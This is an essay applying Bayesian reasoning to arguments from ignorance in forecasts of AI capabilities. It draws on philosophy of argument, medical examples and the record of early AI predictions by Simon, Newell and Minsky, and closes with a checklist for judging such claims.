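Suppose that nobody can yet explain how a machine could do X. If X is impossible, a correct explanation is certain to be missing, because there isn't one to find. If X is possible, people may simply not have found the explanation yet. Call the probability of that *q*. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if X is impossible than if X is possible, is then

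1/*q*.

Take someone who would have put the chance that X is possible at 80% before considering whether anyone can explain it. After learning that nobody can, this person should put it at

0.8*q*/(0.8*q* + 0.2).

If *q* is 0.9, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1 and the probability falls from 80% to 78%. If *q* is 0.2, the ratio is 5 and the probability falls to 44%. So two people can agree that nobody can explain X, and agree about everything else they knew beforehand, but reach very different answers because they disagree about *q*. For the probability to fall to 1%, *q* would have to be about 0.0025, which means people would have had a 99.75% chance of finding the explanation by now if there was one.

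A missing explanation is easy to count twice. Most people who say that a capability is 80% likely to be possible already know that nobody can explain how it could arise, and have roughly allowed for that. They shouldn't lower their estimate again when a critic reminds them.

The philosopher Elliott Sober used fossils to explain how much absent evidence should count. A fossil intermediate between two living species is evidence that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one is evidence against a shared ancestor, but usually very weak evidence, because few animals leave fossils and people find few of those. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of finding an intermediate is 5% if the species share an ancestor and 0.1% if they don't. Finding one favours a shared ancestor by 50 to 1. Not finding one favours separate ancestry by 0.999 to 0.95, or about 1.05 to 1. Similarly, a correct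 explanation of how a capability could arise would show that the capability is possible, but the lack of one may be only very weak evidence that it is impossible.

### Why some arguments from ignorance are better than others

Philosophers of argument had noticed the role of *q* without writing it as a number. Hinton's condition is that the evidence would have turned up if the claim were true, which here means asking how large 1 − *q* is. Douglas Walton's version is that people would know the claim to be true if it were, and Hinton objects that this doesn't specify who would know or why. Walton gives an example in which such a condition fails. Some of Aristotle's works are lost, so we can't conclude that he never discussed a subject just because the surviving works don't mention it.

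Psychologists then used probability to assess the strength of arguments from ignorance. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, held that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended the account to circular and slippery-slope arguments. On their view, an argument's strength depends on how likely the conclusion was beforehand and how much more likely the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false.

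Their standard example is a drug test. Suppose that a drug has a 50% chance of being toxic, and that the test detects 70% of toxic drugs and clears 90% of safe ones. If the test finds a toxic effect, the drug is about 88% likely to be toxic (0.35/0.40). If it finds nothing, the drug is 75% likely to be safe (0.45/0.60). The second inference is an argument from ignorance, and it is a bit weaker than the first but still legitimate.

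Most people seem to reason roughly like this. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) reports that people in an earlier experiment responded to whether one study or fifty had failed to find a side effect. In a new experiment, 72 students at Cardiff University rated arguments from 0 to 10. Some of the arguments concluded that something was true because a source did not deny it. For example, the argument that a book was on the shelf because the library catalogue did not list it as absent averaged 6.2. Across all four subjects, which included a secret treaty that newspapers had not denied, such arguments averaged only 3.4. These ratings count against the idea that people find every argument of this form equally bad. However, they show what people find convincing, which could differ from what ought to convince them, and none of the arguments concerned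 a missing explanation.

The philosopher of science Brewer argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that absent evidence can matter even where people would not strongly expect to find it. Geologists who study the distant past rarely have that expectation, but they still use absences. Brewer thinks they are right to do so because an absence gives them a starting point for testing related hypotheses. This view is compatible with the calculation, which gives an absence some weight whenever *q* is below 1. It also suggests that researchers would do better to ask which part of an explanation is missing and look for it than to argue over the missing explanation.

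### What makes *q* small

In *Arguing from Ignorance*, Cummings (2020) uses medical examples to discuss when a lack of evidence means much. Early in the British epidemic of BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, officials encouraged people to keep eating beef because there was no evidence that the disease could spread to humans. But diseases of this type take years to produce symptoms, so there would have been no evidence that early even if it could. In 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught it from beef. Cummings also asks whether investigators had enough money, looked at enough cases, and had the right expertise. If officials test 10,000 restaurant workers for hepatitis but read only 2,500 of the results, finding no cases means much less than if they had read them all.

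The same things matter in a search for an explanation. Suppose that researchers have a 3% chance each year of finding the explanation of X, if there is one. After *n* years,

*q* = 0.97ⁿ,

which is 0.74 after ten years and 0.22 after fifty. Fifty years of failure would then take our 80% down to 47%.

This assumes that they are looking in the right place. If there is an even chance that the explanation lies in a direction that nobody is exploring, *q* after fifty years is

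0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.61,

and the 80% falls only to 71%. More years of the same search could never bring *q* below 0.5. A thousand researchers who share one assumption are in some ways a single search, and this is why a change of method in a field can make decades of earlier failure much less informative.

A missing explanation also counts for more in fields where people usually explain things before they do them. Doctors often use treatments they can't explain. Surgeons began using ether in 1846, and scientists still don't fully understand how general anaesthetics work. In 1845 nobody could have explained how breathing a vapour would let a patient sleep through an amputation, but that was no reason to doubt it, because doctors lacked explanations for most of the treatments that worked. Engineers normally do the calculations before they build a bridge, so if none of them can explain how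 a proposed bridge would stand up, it probably won't.

Critics can also make *q* larger without noticing, by asking for a more detailed explanation. Almost nobody can give a complete account of how a large language model does what it already does. If a critic asks for an equally complete account of a future capability, *q* is close to 1, and the lack of one is very weak evidence that the capability is impossible. The lack of even a rough sketch would be stronger evidence, but a critic who relies on it has to accept a rough sketch when somebody offers one.

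For most capabilities that people argue about in AI, *q* is probably high. The search has lasted about seventy years, but for much of that time computers were too slow to test the ideas that later worked, and researchers now often get results before they understand them. A lower figure would be reasonable for a narrow claim about a method that many people have studied closely.

### From possible to soon

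Even someone who is certain that X is possible still needs to estimate when it will happen. Let E mean that somebody correctly explains how a machine could do X by a certain date, and let S mean that a machine can do X by then. The chance of success is

P(S) = P(E) × P(S | E) + P(not E) × P(S | not E),

where P(S | E) is the chance of success if somebody has found the explanation.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody explains how to do X by the date, and an 80% chance of success if they do. The chance of getting both an explanation and success is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so a forecaster who asks only when somebody will work out how to do X will answer 24%. But builders might also succeed without an explanation, as they did with the networks that learned to add. If there is a 40% chance of success without an explanation, that adds 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the total is 52%.

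The 40% is the easiest figure to dispute. Anyone who thinks, as David Deutsch did about creativity, that the explanation has to come first will replace it with zero, which leaves the total at 24%. At 10%, the total would be 31%. One way to choose the figure is to ask whether a computer can score attempts at X with little computation and whether there are plenty of examples to learn from. Both are true of addition, but neither is true of running a hospital well for ten years, so it would be surprising if builders managed that by training alone.

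The two calculations also have to be consistent. Someone who thinks X is only 44% likely to be possible can't use all the figures above. X must be possible if anybody correctly explains it, so the 30% chance of a correct explanation is part of that 44%. That leaves at most 14% for success without an explanation, so the total can't be more than 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. People make the same kind of error when they say a capability is probably impossible but also give it an even chance within thirty years.

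### When nobody can name an obstacle

The same arithmetic applies when people predict that X will arrive because they know of nothing that would stop it. If X is going to arrive within ten years, no obstacle prevents it, so nobody can have found one. If X is not going to arrive by then, there is some probability *r* that people have still failed to identify what will prevent it. The likelihood ratio in favour of arrival is therefore 1/*r*. Someone who starts at 20% should go up to 22% if *r* is 0.9, and to 56% if *r* is 0.2.

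Hahn and colleagues give the example of asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and hearing that he hasn't said he isn't. He is almost certainly coming if everyone has replied, but you have learned nothing if nobody has. Similarly, when people predict a machine unlike any that exists, the lack of a known obstacle is only weak evidence that it can be built, because many obstacles show up only when somebody tries to build it.

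Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the best-known early promises in an address in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would become chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would be programs or statements about programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their evidence. One program had learned to tell the letter A from 0, another found proofs in logic, a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and a computer in Illinois composed counterpoint. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few".

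They had working programs to point to, so they weren't simply arguing from ignorance. But they also said that in a "visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. To get from those programs to that prediction, they had to assume that nothing much harder lay in between, which nobody could know when the field was only a few years old.

The promises got larger. According to *Intelligence is not Artificial*, a history of the field, Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that within a generation people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. Both deadlines passed long ago.

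In his 1973 report, James Lighthill blamed much of the field's disappointing progress on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities that had also troubled chess programmers. It can make a method that works very well on toy problems useless on real ones. Newell and Simon knew about this problem and designed their rules of thumb to avoid it, but they underestimated it. Their experience is a warning against assuming that somebody will deal with a known difficulty. Lighthill made the opposite mistake when he argued in a televised debate that year that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. The combinatorial explosion is a reason to doubt only programs that depend on searching.

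In a 2017 essay on bad predictions about AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned about arguments from magic. He imagined showing a smartphone to Isaac Newton, who could not have explained how it worked and so would not have known its limits. Newton might have expected it to shine forever without recharging, or to turn lead into gold. Brooks thought people treat future AI the same way, and that nobody can refute a claim about a machine with no known limits. He isn't neutral, since he believes most of the work in AI still lies ahead, but the point doesn't depend on that belief. If we don't know how a machine would work, we also don't know what would stop it from working. This ignorance makes *q* high, which weakens the case for impossibility, but it makes *r* high as well.

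Armstrong and Sotala examined a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away. These findings are a good reason to distrust a date that rests on an expert's opinion. But Simon's and Minsky's forecasts, like Newcomb's, are famous because they were wrong. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* cites a survey of 63 researchers, which Donald Michie published in the early 1970s, as a sign that the field soon gave up its early optimism. It also notes that people who make public statements tend to be more optimistic than people who answer surveys. Muehlhauser (2016) examined whether the record of hype should change today's forecasts. That record should lower our trust in Simon's method, which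 was to extend a short run of successes to everything else, but forecasters who use a different method should be judged on that method's record.

### Who has to prove what

People on each side often say that the other side has the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues argue that appealing to the burden of proof explains less than it seems to. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a bad argument because ghosts were unlikely to begin with and our ways of checking would probably not reveal their absence. Logic textbooks say instead that it unfairly shifts the burden of proof, but if a lack of disproof were good evidence for ghosts, the speaker would have given a proper reason and shifted nothing. Someone who complains about a shifted burden has therefore assumed that the argument is weak and still has to explain why.

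Walton's case studies of misuse include the hearings held by Senator Joseph McCarthy. In 1950, McCarthy told the Senate that he had little information about one official except that nothing in the files disproved the official's Communist connections. This was worthless as evidence because a file would rarely contain such a disproof, even for an innocent person. We can see this without first deciding who had the burden of proof.

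A burden of proof is useful when people have to act before they know. If a jury thinks a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty, the court acquits, but nobody concludes that the defendant is probably innocent. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some arguments from ignorance are cogent even where we wouldn't expect to know the truth. The claim is most plausible in cases like this one, where the conclusion is about what to do.

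The distinction matters in a dispute that began in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. This puts the burden of proof on the developers. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently worked on AI at the White House, objected that the demand was too vague to turn into policy. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

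Suppose that wrongly allowing the work would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly delaying it. Delay is then the better choice whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 3% can sign while thinking that superintelligence probably won't happen. A critic can dispute the 100-to-1 ratio or ask, as Ball in effect did, what would count as meeting the burden of proof. It would be a mistake to treat the signatures as evidence that superintelligence is coming, or the lack of proof as an answer to the signatories.

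### Five questions and a theorem

These questions work equally well on a claim that machines will never do something and on a claim that they certainly will:

1. What exactly is the task, which methods does the claim cover, and by what date?
2. What reason is left if we remove "nobody can explain how" or "nobody can see what would stop it"?
3. If the claim were false, would somebody probably have found that out by now?
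4. Has the speaker allowed for success without an explanation, and for obstacles that appear only when people try?
5. What result would show that the speaker was wrong?

Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" by late 1967. The date and the type of machine are clear, but "important" is vague, and "discover" could mean finding the statement or only finding the proof.

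They had a real reason. A program Newell and Simon wrote with their colleague Cliff Shaw had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on logic. This was good evidence that a computer could find proofs without a fixed recipe. But all 52 theorems were elementary and people had already proved them, so the program's success was very weak evidence that a computer could prove new theorems, and no evidence that it could prove important ones.

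The third question weakens the prediction most. It is whether anyone in 1957 would have known of an obstacle that was going to prevent a computer from doing this by 1967. Hardly anybody had tried harder theorems, so *r* was close to 1 and the lack of a known obstacle was almost no evidence for the prediction. Simon and Newell did expect researchers to improve the programs, but they don't seem to have allowed enough for searches that become unmanageably large, or for the difficulty of deciding which theorems are worth proving.

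The prediction does well on the last question because anyone could check in 1967 that it had failed. In 1996 a program written by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that people had been unable to solve for about sixty years. A person had proposed the conjecture, so the program supplied only the proof. A critic in 1967 would have been right to conclude that Simon and Newell had the date wrong, but wrong to conclude that no computer would ever prove a theorem that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.
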